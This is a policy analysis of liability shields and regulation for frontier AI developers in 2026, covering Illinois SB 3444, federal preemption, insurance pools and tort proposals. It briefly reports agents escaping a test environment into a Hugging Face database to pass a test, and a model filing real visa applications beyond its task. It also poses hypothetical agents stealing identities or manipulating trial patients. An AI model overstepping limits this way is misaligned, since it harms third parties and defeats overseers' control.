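| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Claims over catastrophes | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before release | Intent or recklessness |

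Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company over a call the fraudster made, and Ball thinks it makes even less sense to hold an AI company responsible for whatever people do with intelligence. The proposal also reflects distrust of the courts. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money, and judges and juries with no expertise would end up writing the first safety standards for AI. Only about half of the money from tort litigation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent in the federal vaccine injury programme.

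Private bodies licensed by a government commission would carry out the audits. Companies could choose among these bodies, so they might all choose the most lenient. To deter this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke the licence of a private regulator that overlooks serious failures, and every company it had certified would immediately lose its immunity.

The weakness of full immunity is that misuse by customers may be among the greatest dangers. If somebody used a certified model to cripple a hospital's computers, the patients could sue the attacker, who might be abroad or penniless, but could not sue the developer for negligence. Ball suggests that legislators could end the full immunity above some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage.

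Ball also points out that many industries with this kind of immunity are among the most heavily regulated in the country, and argues that statutes deal better than lawsuits with grave misuse of such technologies. The safe harbour therefore openly exchanges lawsuits for supervision, as the vaccine law of 1986 did. If strict supervision followed, that would be the scheme's purpose, not a backlash.

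The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, is narrower. A patient harmed by a mistaken AI diagnosis could still sue the doctor. The reasoning is that a professional who knows a tool's limits should decide when to trust it, which resembles the reasoning behind the rule that a vaccine maker need only warn the doctor. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Illinois considers a shield for disasters

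Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in the Illinois Senate in February 2026. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. It protects the developer from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result either from somebody creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

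The bill protects developers only when the harm is enormous. If a model, acting on its own, criminally destroyed computer systems worth $900 million, the owners could sue the developer for ordinary negligence. If the loss were $1.1 billion, they would have to prove recklessness or intent, provided the developer had published its documents and followed its protocol. A careless developer could therefore owe less for the larger loss. Ball's optional threshold would do the reverse, weakening or ending protection once the damage became large.

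The conditions were also easy to meet. The developer would write its own protocol and could redact trade secrets from the published version. It would not need to publish anything for a new model if it expected no material difference in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify instead by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. The bill set up no compensation fund and would lapse if federal rules came to overlap with it.

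OpenAI supported the bill. Quartz (2026) quotes a spokesperson who praised approaches that reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Another OpenAI representative testified against a patchwork of state rules and asked for a federal framework. Anthropic, its main rival, opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes an Anthropic official who called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic preferred SB 3261, the bill on safety plans and children, which also added some liability.

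Law professors also criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Gabriel Weil, who has helped draft bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

One argument for limiting liability in disasters comes from Shavell's theory that lawsuits work badly when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. But the companies concerned could pay $1 billion. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $900 billion. The argument is stronger for losses of hundreds of billions, but Shavell would then want strict rules to replace the lawsuits, and SB 3444 offered only a document on a website.

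The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) never left committee. Its deadline was extended three times before the Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. That month, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* described OpenAI's shift in Illinois as a response to a changing political mood.

OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed another bill, SB 315, which the legislature also passed in May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). According to Capitol News Illinois, it applies to the largest models, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and sets reporting standards for risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It mirrors laws that California and New York adopted in late 2025, but adds an outside audit.

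MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that audits start in 2028. The law is mostly light regulation, and only the attorney general can enforce it. It does not shield anyone from liability, since an injured person who can't sue under the statute can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

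Illinois considered a shield, dropped it and passed new duties within four months of the first bill's introduction. The shield never took effect, so the new duties were not a reaction to harm it had caused.

### Overriding state AI laws

The industry has put much of its effort into seeking federal preemption of state AI laws. This would free developers from state regulators, but whether it would also free them from lawsuits depends on how it is worded.

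President Trump tried to discourage state AI rules with warnings, but six months later Illinois and other states were going ahead with them anyway (Levy, 2026). In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework advising lawmakers to avoid "open-ended liability, that could give rise to excessive litigation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill on AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use them. Large developers would have to publish their methods for handling catastrophic risk and could face fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards on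 transparency, audits and whistleblowers.

Most injury suits would probably survive such a clause, because ordinary negligence law applies to everybody and does not specifically regulate AI. But the Supreme Court eventually read the 1976 medical device law as blocking many injury suits over those devices, so this isn't certain.

Brad Carson, whose group campaigned against the draft, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. Transformer's article on the campaign against federal rules makes nearly the opposite complaint about the industry's tactics, that opponents of regulation spent a year blocking federal action and got the Illinois law as a result. If that is right, the backlash was against the absence of rules, as in Wheeler's and West's versions of the argument, and had little to do with liability.

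### What the labs asked for in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the leading AI companies to slow down together. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let the companies discuss safety.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this as a request for immunity. On 15 September he warned a House committee against any liability exemption, saying that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). In a television interview six days later, he said that the labs were warning of a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and wanted the government to give them "a liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The 10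 per cent figure came from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, who had offered it as the upper limit of the risk over the next decade.

Bessent misdescribed the request. An antitrust waiver protects companies from claims that they conspired against competitors or customers. It would not stop someone injured by an AI system from suing the developer. A 2015 law set a precedent by letting companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would extend that law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think it needed a waiver.

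Still, the suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI had supported a real liability shield in Illinois only five months earlier. Others distrusted the waiver itself. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought companies would look like blackmailers if they demanded their preferred rules as a condition of slowing down.

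The March framework had asked Congress to limit litigation. Six months later a member of the same cabinet used "liability shield" as an accusation.

### Stricter control without a shield

By then the federal government had already moved from encouragement to control. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes it as setting up a voluntary scheme for evaluation and early access. According to PolicyRisk's *White House Moves to Fast-Track and Shield U.S. AI Development*, officials had 30 days to form a clearinghouse, which companies could join, to find and repair software vulnerabilities.

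Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July, after Anthropic had added safeguards. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, the legal analysis site Lawfare described the outcome as a licensing system in practice. Requiring prior approval is heavy regulation, even without a dedicated statute.

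The motive for the Commerce Department's action is disputed. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms against using its AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation unconstitutional. The Brennan Center says the Commerce Department's action raised questions about whether this dispute had played a part, and the administration's allies deny that it did. In July, after complaints about the curbs, the White House was exploring a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026).

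The same month, OpenAI disclosed that agents had broken out of their test environment and into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to pass the test. Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible. None of the proposed shields would have changed who was liable. Ball's safe harbour excludes harm from a developer's own use of a model, including a model's escape from testing. The damage was far too small to count as a critical harm in Illinois, and no doctor or lawyer was involved.

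OpenAI once opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law, but later asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The headline *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the request to the company's own security failures. Strict rules can also favour established companies, so the request doesn't prove that OpenAI changed its view of regulation.

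On 29 September six companies signed an accord with Trump, who two weeks earlier had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The non-binding accord endorses outside audits and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the companies may be allowed to set up their own self-regulatory body. In December Reuters reported that all six had agreed to appoint safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

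These controls all came while people could sue AI developers under ordinary law. The forced withdrawals were about dangerous capabilities, and the accord followed a series of alarming incidents. The officials who imposed the controls did not complain that victims had lost in court. A defender of the backlash claim could still argue that liability was weak in practice, since Ball himself describes an implicit wall around software.

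### Leniency for companies that report

Trump assigned a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. Its first action concerned Anthropic. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

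The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents at once and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, confirms that the visa applications prompted the order.

In November the task force tried persuasion instead. According to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, officials told federal agencies at a closed meeting on the 12th to limit the penalties companies might face over cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months. They feared that the old enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information. The account comes from an unnamed official, and the exact terms are uncertain.

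*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article from the software company Emergent, misleadingly calls the task force's advice a "liability safe harbor". The advice concerned penalties from government agencies, and a task force has no power to stop private lawsuits. That limit may determine whether the advice works, because a company that reports an incident could be giving evidence to the people it hurt, and so may still prefer to keep quiet.

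### Congress considers more liability

Most liability proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue AI companies. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties have since sought civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, arguing that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to claim damages from developers, and a separate framework on catastrophic risk from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

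Other bills would regulate directly. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers one from June on disclosing models' dangerous capabilities. The most ambitious plan was still under negotiation in September between John Thune, the Senate majority leader, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on its terms:

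- Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe.
- The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. It was also unclear whether an injured person could sue over a breach of the duty. If the government alone could enforce the duty, and the clause on state laws also covered lawsuits, the bill would give developers both heavy regulation and broad protection from lawsuits.

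Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which draws partly on Reuters, reports that they plan to require independent testing and may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. Trump could veto any bill they pass.

### Europe makes it easier to sue

The European Union's revised law on defective products applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. Liability stays strict, as under the 1985 law. The law covers harms including medically recognised psychological damage and the loss of personal data. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its effects if the technology is so complex that a claimant would have excessive difficulty proving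 them. The new law also removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective products at €70 million or more.

Only individuals can claim under the law, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. It does not cover purely financial losses, and manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product, unless a country removes that defence. In 2025, the European Commission also abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability that would have helped people prove negligence claims.

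Europe added this liability to an AI Act that already regulates advanced models, so it has not treated lawsuits and rules as alternatives. Under SB 3444, by contrast, a developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements could have gained immunity for a catastrophe in Illinois, while remaining strictly liable to people its product injured in Europe.

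## What would the pattern predict for frontier AI?

AI developers have no general shield from lawsuits, so any forecast depends on what protection, if any, legislators give them. Congress could grant broad immunity, cap liability and pool the insurance as it did for nuclear power, protect only developers that pass audits, or leave ordinary tort law in place. The closest past cases suggest a different reaction to each.

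| Arrangement | Closest past cases | Likely reaction | Timing in those cases | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad immunity | Online platforms, guns, Covid-19 vaccines | Attempts to repeal the shield or get around it, perhaps strict rules too | 5 to 22 years after the shield | Moderate about attacks on the shield, low about strict rules |
| Liability cap with pooled insurance | Nuclear power | Strict rules after an accident, pressure to raise the cap | Within months of the accident | Moderate, but the cap itself may add nothing |
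| Safe harbour tied to audits | Michigan medicines, medical devices | Repeal or narrowing of the shield | 28 years in Michigan, never for devices | Low |
| Ordinary tort law | Medicines before 1938, cars before 1966 | Strict rules after a disaster or scandal, or a campaign for a shield | Within a year of the trigger | Moderate |

### Broad immunity

A law that blocked most injury claims against AI developers would most resemble Section 230, the gun act and the Covid-19 protections. Opponents have fought all three, often by looking for ways around the shield, and the same would probably happen with AI. New Mexico got around Section 230 by suing Meta over the company's own statements to users, and AI developers publish many statements about how safe their models are.

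It is uncertain whether heavy regulation would also follow. The United States still regulates platforms less than Europe does, and Congress has added few rules on guns since 2005. Carson compares federal preemption of state AI laws to Section 230 and worries that the protection might have no end date. On that view, the danger of immunity is that strict rules would never come.

Any backlash against an AI liability shield would probably start sooner than the backlash against platforms did. Most Americans still approved of technology companies 19 years after Section 230 passed, but most already worry about AI. Families are suing chatbot companies, so an immunity that ended pending lawsuits over teenagers' deaths would have identifiable victims from its first day. The 2002 shield for makers of vaccine ingredients also interrupted lawsuits in progress, and it lasted no more than three months.

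Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, comes closest to defending protection this broad. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (Frazier, 2025) argued that it was too early to rely mainly on lawsuits, because social norms about AI were still forming and judges without technical knowledge could accidentally steer its development. Frazier wanted a federal moratorium on state AI laws. In the National Law Review, Frazier also warned that New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large developers, would create vested interests that made it hard to undo, which is a different concern from regulatory backlash.

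Weil replied to Frazier in an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. Weil argued that disagreement about AI's dangers is a reason to prefer lawsuits, because they don't require agreement in advance. Weil also argued that strict liability would not create a patchwork of state requirements, since a company would pay for the harm it caused whatever precautions each state favoured. Weil was open to federal liability rules but thought that a moratorium without them would leave no accountability.

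### A cap and a pool

Cristian Trout has done the most to apply the nuclear model to AI, and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents. In the 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed that developers alone should pay for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove fault, but developers' liability would be capped. Trout argued that insurers need a cap to offer affordable cover, and that a company's assets limit what it can pay anyway. Trout also argued that raising the cap far above $200 billion would mostly make developers do less, without making them more careful.

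Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring each of the few frontier AI companies to carry at least about $2 billion of catastrophe insurance. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the insured amount each year, and Trout expects most to refuse to go far beyond $500 million. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to set up a jointly owned mutual insurer, and to threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if the developers don't. Developers could not use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to restrain it.

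Trout expects an accident to trigger the backlash. One careless company could cause an "AI Three Mile Island" that ruins the industry's reputation and pushes governments to restrict all of it. The nuclear record supports this, since Japan, which had no liability cap, reacted far more harshly than France, which had a very low one. An AI industry with capped liability should therefore expect strict rules soon after a serious accident, and a milder debate over the size of the cap whenever it comes up for renewal.

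Pooling the cost of accidents might not prevent them. The American pool did not get reactor owners to police themselves before Three Mile Island. Trout notes that owners owed the pool money only after an accident, and concludes that premiums paid in advance work better. Shared liability can also encourage companies to stay silent. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both began to come out, and other reactor owners pressed for the settlement that ended the case.

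Other writers read the nuclear model more generously. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that private insurers and the industry bear the first losses from AI and that the government cover the rest, in return for security and transparency requirements. It says the nuclear system has the same three layers, but the government's guarantee to large American reactors ended in 1982. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that a liability cap could attract AI companies into voluntary safety standards. Reactor owners are weak evidence for that, because they already needed a federal licence before they got the cap.

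Somebody would also have to decide which events count as an "AI incident", and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what qualifies. The NRC has never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so if payments to AI victims depended on a similar declaration, they might never arrive.

### A safe harbour for audited developers

Ball's proposed safe harbour would protect certified developers from lawsuits over what their customers do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains Ball's concern about lawsuits over misuse. Negligence law makes companies responsible for harm they could reasonably foresee. A railway has a limited range of foreseeable misuses, but people can put intelligence to nearly any use, so it is hard to say what a developer could not have foreseen. Ball imagines someone selling water from a spring that gives apes human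 intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers do.

Unlike the water seller, a developer can train a model to refuse to help with a particular crime and can watch for suspicious requests. That is a reason to hold developers to some standard of care over misuse, though not to make them pay for all of it.

Ball argues about who is best placed to deal with misuse and does not predict a backlash. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball also says that innovative technologies often have limited liability, citing Covid-19 vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone masts and social media. But two of those four have the most contested liability shields in the country.

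Michigan's drug immunity is the closest American precedent for an AI safe harbour, since it too depended on passing an official review. Michigan's patients could see people in other states collecting money over the same drug, and people harmed by AI would be in a similar position if only one state had a safe harbour. Federal protection for approved medical devices creates no such contrast, because patients in every state face the same barrier, and Congress has left that protection in place. A state safe harbour may therefore be more vulnerable to repeal than a federal one, although two examples are weak evidence.

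No past shield relied on competing private auditors. If a certified model caused a disaster, legislators would probably blame the auditors and give their job to a government agency. The strict rules would then result from poor supervision, even if no injured person had lost a lawsuit. The nearest parallel is from 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it promoted the industry it regulated.

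### Ordinary tort law, or something stronger

Without a liability shield, AI developers can't face a backlash against one, but they could still face strict rules. Medicines and cars became heavily regulated while people could sue their makers. Lawsuits could also lead to a shield. Gun makers won theirs seven years after cities began suing them, and vaccine makers won theirs about eight years after their wave of lawsuits started. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024, so a similar delay would bring a shield for AI developers in about 2031 or 2032.

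Weil, who wants more liability than ordinary law provides, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that had done all the standard safety testing would probably escape a negligence claim even if its engineers knew that users could get past the safeguards. Strict liability would hold the developer responsible anyway, as it does people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Weil also helped design a Rhode Island bill for cases where nobody else is to blame. If a user told an AI agent to start a profitable business and it secretly stole people's identities, the developer would have to pay the victims.

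To address disasters too large for any company to pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an AI system recruiting patients for a risky drug trial manipulates them into joining, and some are badly hurt. Because the case shows that the system deceives people, the court would award damages for the catastrophe the system might have caused as well as for the injuries.

This works only if near misses are common. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, courts can collect a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost each time. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. If a company could pay at most that much per near miss, 1,000 near misses could cover a $20 trillion catastrophe, but ten could cover only $200 billion. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, the government may need to approve models in advance, as it does medicines.

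Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and perhaps unconstitutional, and that courts would guess wildly at the size of the avoided disaster. Companies might find it safer to spend on lawyers than on safety. This fits Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that rich companies escape large, rare penalties more easily than small, regular ones. An insurance premium is a regular cost, so their argument supports Trout's position.

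Weil argues for liability on the basis of incentives and does not predict a backlash. Weil also rejects a nuclear-style liability cap for AI, arguing that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody can yet write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe.

Writing for Lawfare, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one, but they want lawsuits to cover the period before regulation is in place. Ramakrishnan also warns in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If so, ordinary tort law, like a shield, could keep dangers hidden, and a later scandal could be as bad as one that followed a shield.

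### A serious accident could override the liability rule

People could sue Cutter and the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide, and both disasters led to stricter supervision within a year. Under any of the four arrangements, an AI accident that killed many people would probably do the same. This prediction is based on the number of examples, though historians mostly study the disasters that led to laws.

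The content of the new rules would depend heavily on which proposals were ready. In 1938 Congress added drug approval to a bill it had been debating for five years. The equivalent for AI could be the Senate draft on unsafe models that Stan describes. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the negotiators differed over how far to go. After a disaster they might quickly agree, and the resulting law could combine strict rules with some protection from state lawsuits. Anyone studying that law years later could easily mistake it for a backlash against a shield.

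Congress might also rescue the industry. Trout points out that a government dependent on a few AI companies may be reluctant to let them fail, and that a bailout and a regulatory backlash are partly alternatives.

### Where the past is a poor guide

AI changes faster than the law did in any of the earlier cases. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that training with that much computing would cost about $155 million in 2024 but only $31 million by 2029, when new models of that size would fall below the law's cost threshold. A liability shield with similar thresholds could become outdated just as quickly and protect the wrong companies. If a reaction took 20 or 30 years to arrive,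 many generations of models would be released in the meantime.

The size of the possible harm is a more basic problem. In every case in the record, courts and legislatures kept working after the damage. Weil notes that nobody can sue over human extinction, and a disaster well short of that could stop the legal system from working. No backlash could correct a mistake on that scale, so a theory about backlash is little help in deciding how to prevent such a disaster.

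Weil thinks the obvious comparison for AI misuse, guns, is a loose one. Nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can try to block harmful uses. Nuclear law may be a closer comparison because, as Kierans and colleagues point out, reactor owners remain liable for what outsiders do if the plant's security was inadequate. Jurors who knew that a developer could have blocked an attack would probably be angrier with it than with a phone company whose service was misused.

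There are also very few frontier developers, which makes them easier to regulate, as Ball says, but could also help them bargain. Congress protected vaccine makers partly because two of the three had left the market. The AI companies' importance to national security strengthens their position further. Ball warns that one bad court ruling could set the American industry back by months in its competition with China. But the same security concerns led the government to force the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, when nobody had been hurt and no shield existed. Security concerns could therefore make the government more lenient or stricter, independently of liability.

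Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fit the old cases worst. Regulators can inspect a reactor and close it, but a developer usually can't monitor or recall a model it has released. Ball argues that a developer could always have had stronger safeguards by keeping its model closed, so negligence law would in practice make open-weight developers strictly liable. Weil argues that a release might help rivals catch up and push the leading companies to launch products carelessly, but a victim of those products could not sue the company that released the weights. After an accident with an open-weight model, legislators might well restrict the release of weights, including by developers that had never sought a liability shield.

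### Features that might make a shield last

Four features recur in the shields that caused less trouble, though each has also failed somewhere.

| Feature | Where it seems to have helped | Where it disappointed | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for victims | The September 11 fund | Childhood vaccines, whose shield people still contest | A fund whose fees rise with risk |
| Expiry date | State Covid-19 shields, some of which lapsed | The nuclear cap, which Congress extended by 40 years when the NRC had advised ten | A few years, with a review before renewal |
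| Disclosure duties | Reports that revealed the danger of RotaShield | The nuclear industry, which still missed the warning signs before Three Mile Island | Mandatory incident reports |
| No protection for recklessness | The gun act's exception for knowing violations, which the Sandy Hook families used | The PREP Act, whose exception for wilful misconduct is very hard to use | Loss of protection for gross negligence as well |

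Payment for victims has the best support, because it removes the grievance that campaigners against shields cite most often. A badly designed fund can still weaken safety, as the flat tax on vaccines shows. To set fees that vary with risk, Trout proposes that the government regularly ask developers and independent experts how likely various disasters are, and pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Respondents who expect most others to answer honestly would earn the most by doing the same. Officials could leave out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Trout admits that this method needs more testing.

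Trout also recommends an expiry date so that the programme doesn't outlive its usefulness. The House draft on preemption would last three years, according to Roll Call. Short terms suit a technology that changes this quickly, but only if renewal requires a serious review. Congress could, for example, make renewal depend on an independent count of the claims courts dismissed and the money victims received.

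Disclosure matters more when lawsuits can't bring out the facts. After AI agents escaped their test environments, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called for mandatory incident reports and the power to investigate serious cases. Companies could still hide what they knew, so a company that conceals a danger should lose its protection from liability, as it does under the small-aircraft shield.

An exception for recklessness is the weakest substitute for the others. Victims would have to prove what the developer knew, often without having seen its documents, and most victims of ordinary carelessness would get nothing. The exception therefore works better alongside a fund than as a replacement for one.

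### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

The shortest delay between an early, broad shield and strict rules was five years, for Covid-19 vaccines. So even if Congress gave AI developers immunity in January 2027, seeing no strict rules in 2028 would be almost no evidence against the pattern. Some events would still be informative.

| Event | What it would mean for the backlash claim |
|---|---|
| Courts dismiss injury claims because of a new AI shield, and legislators cite those cases when they pass strict rules | The strongest support available |
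| States that shield developers regulate them more strictly than politically similar states that don't | Good support |
| Congress requires approval of new models while people can still sue developers | Evidence against it, since the rules came without a shield |
| One law contains both a shield and strict rules | Evidence of a bargain |
| An accident leads to similar new rules in the United States and in Europe, where liability for defective software is strict | Evidence that the accident mattered more than the liability rule |
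| Juries award large sums against developers, who then win a shield | Evidence that lawsuits lead to shields |
| The government drops its 2026 controls on models and liability does not change | Evidence of a swing that shields did not cause |

Committee hearing transcripts will be the best place to check for the first of these events, as they were for Michigan's repeal. If Congress adopts strict AI rules after hearing only about dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks or competition with China, a liability shield will be a poor explanation for those rules.
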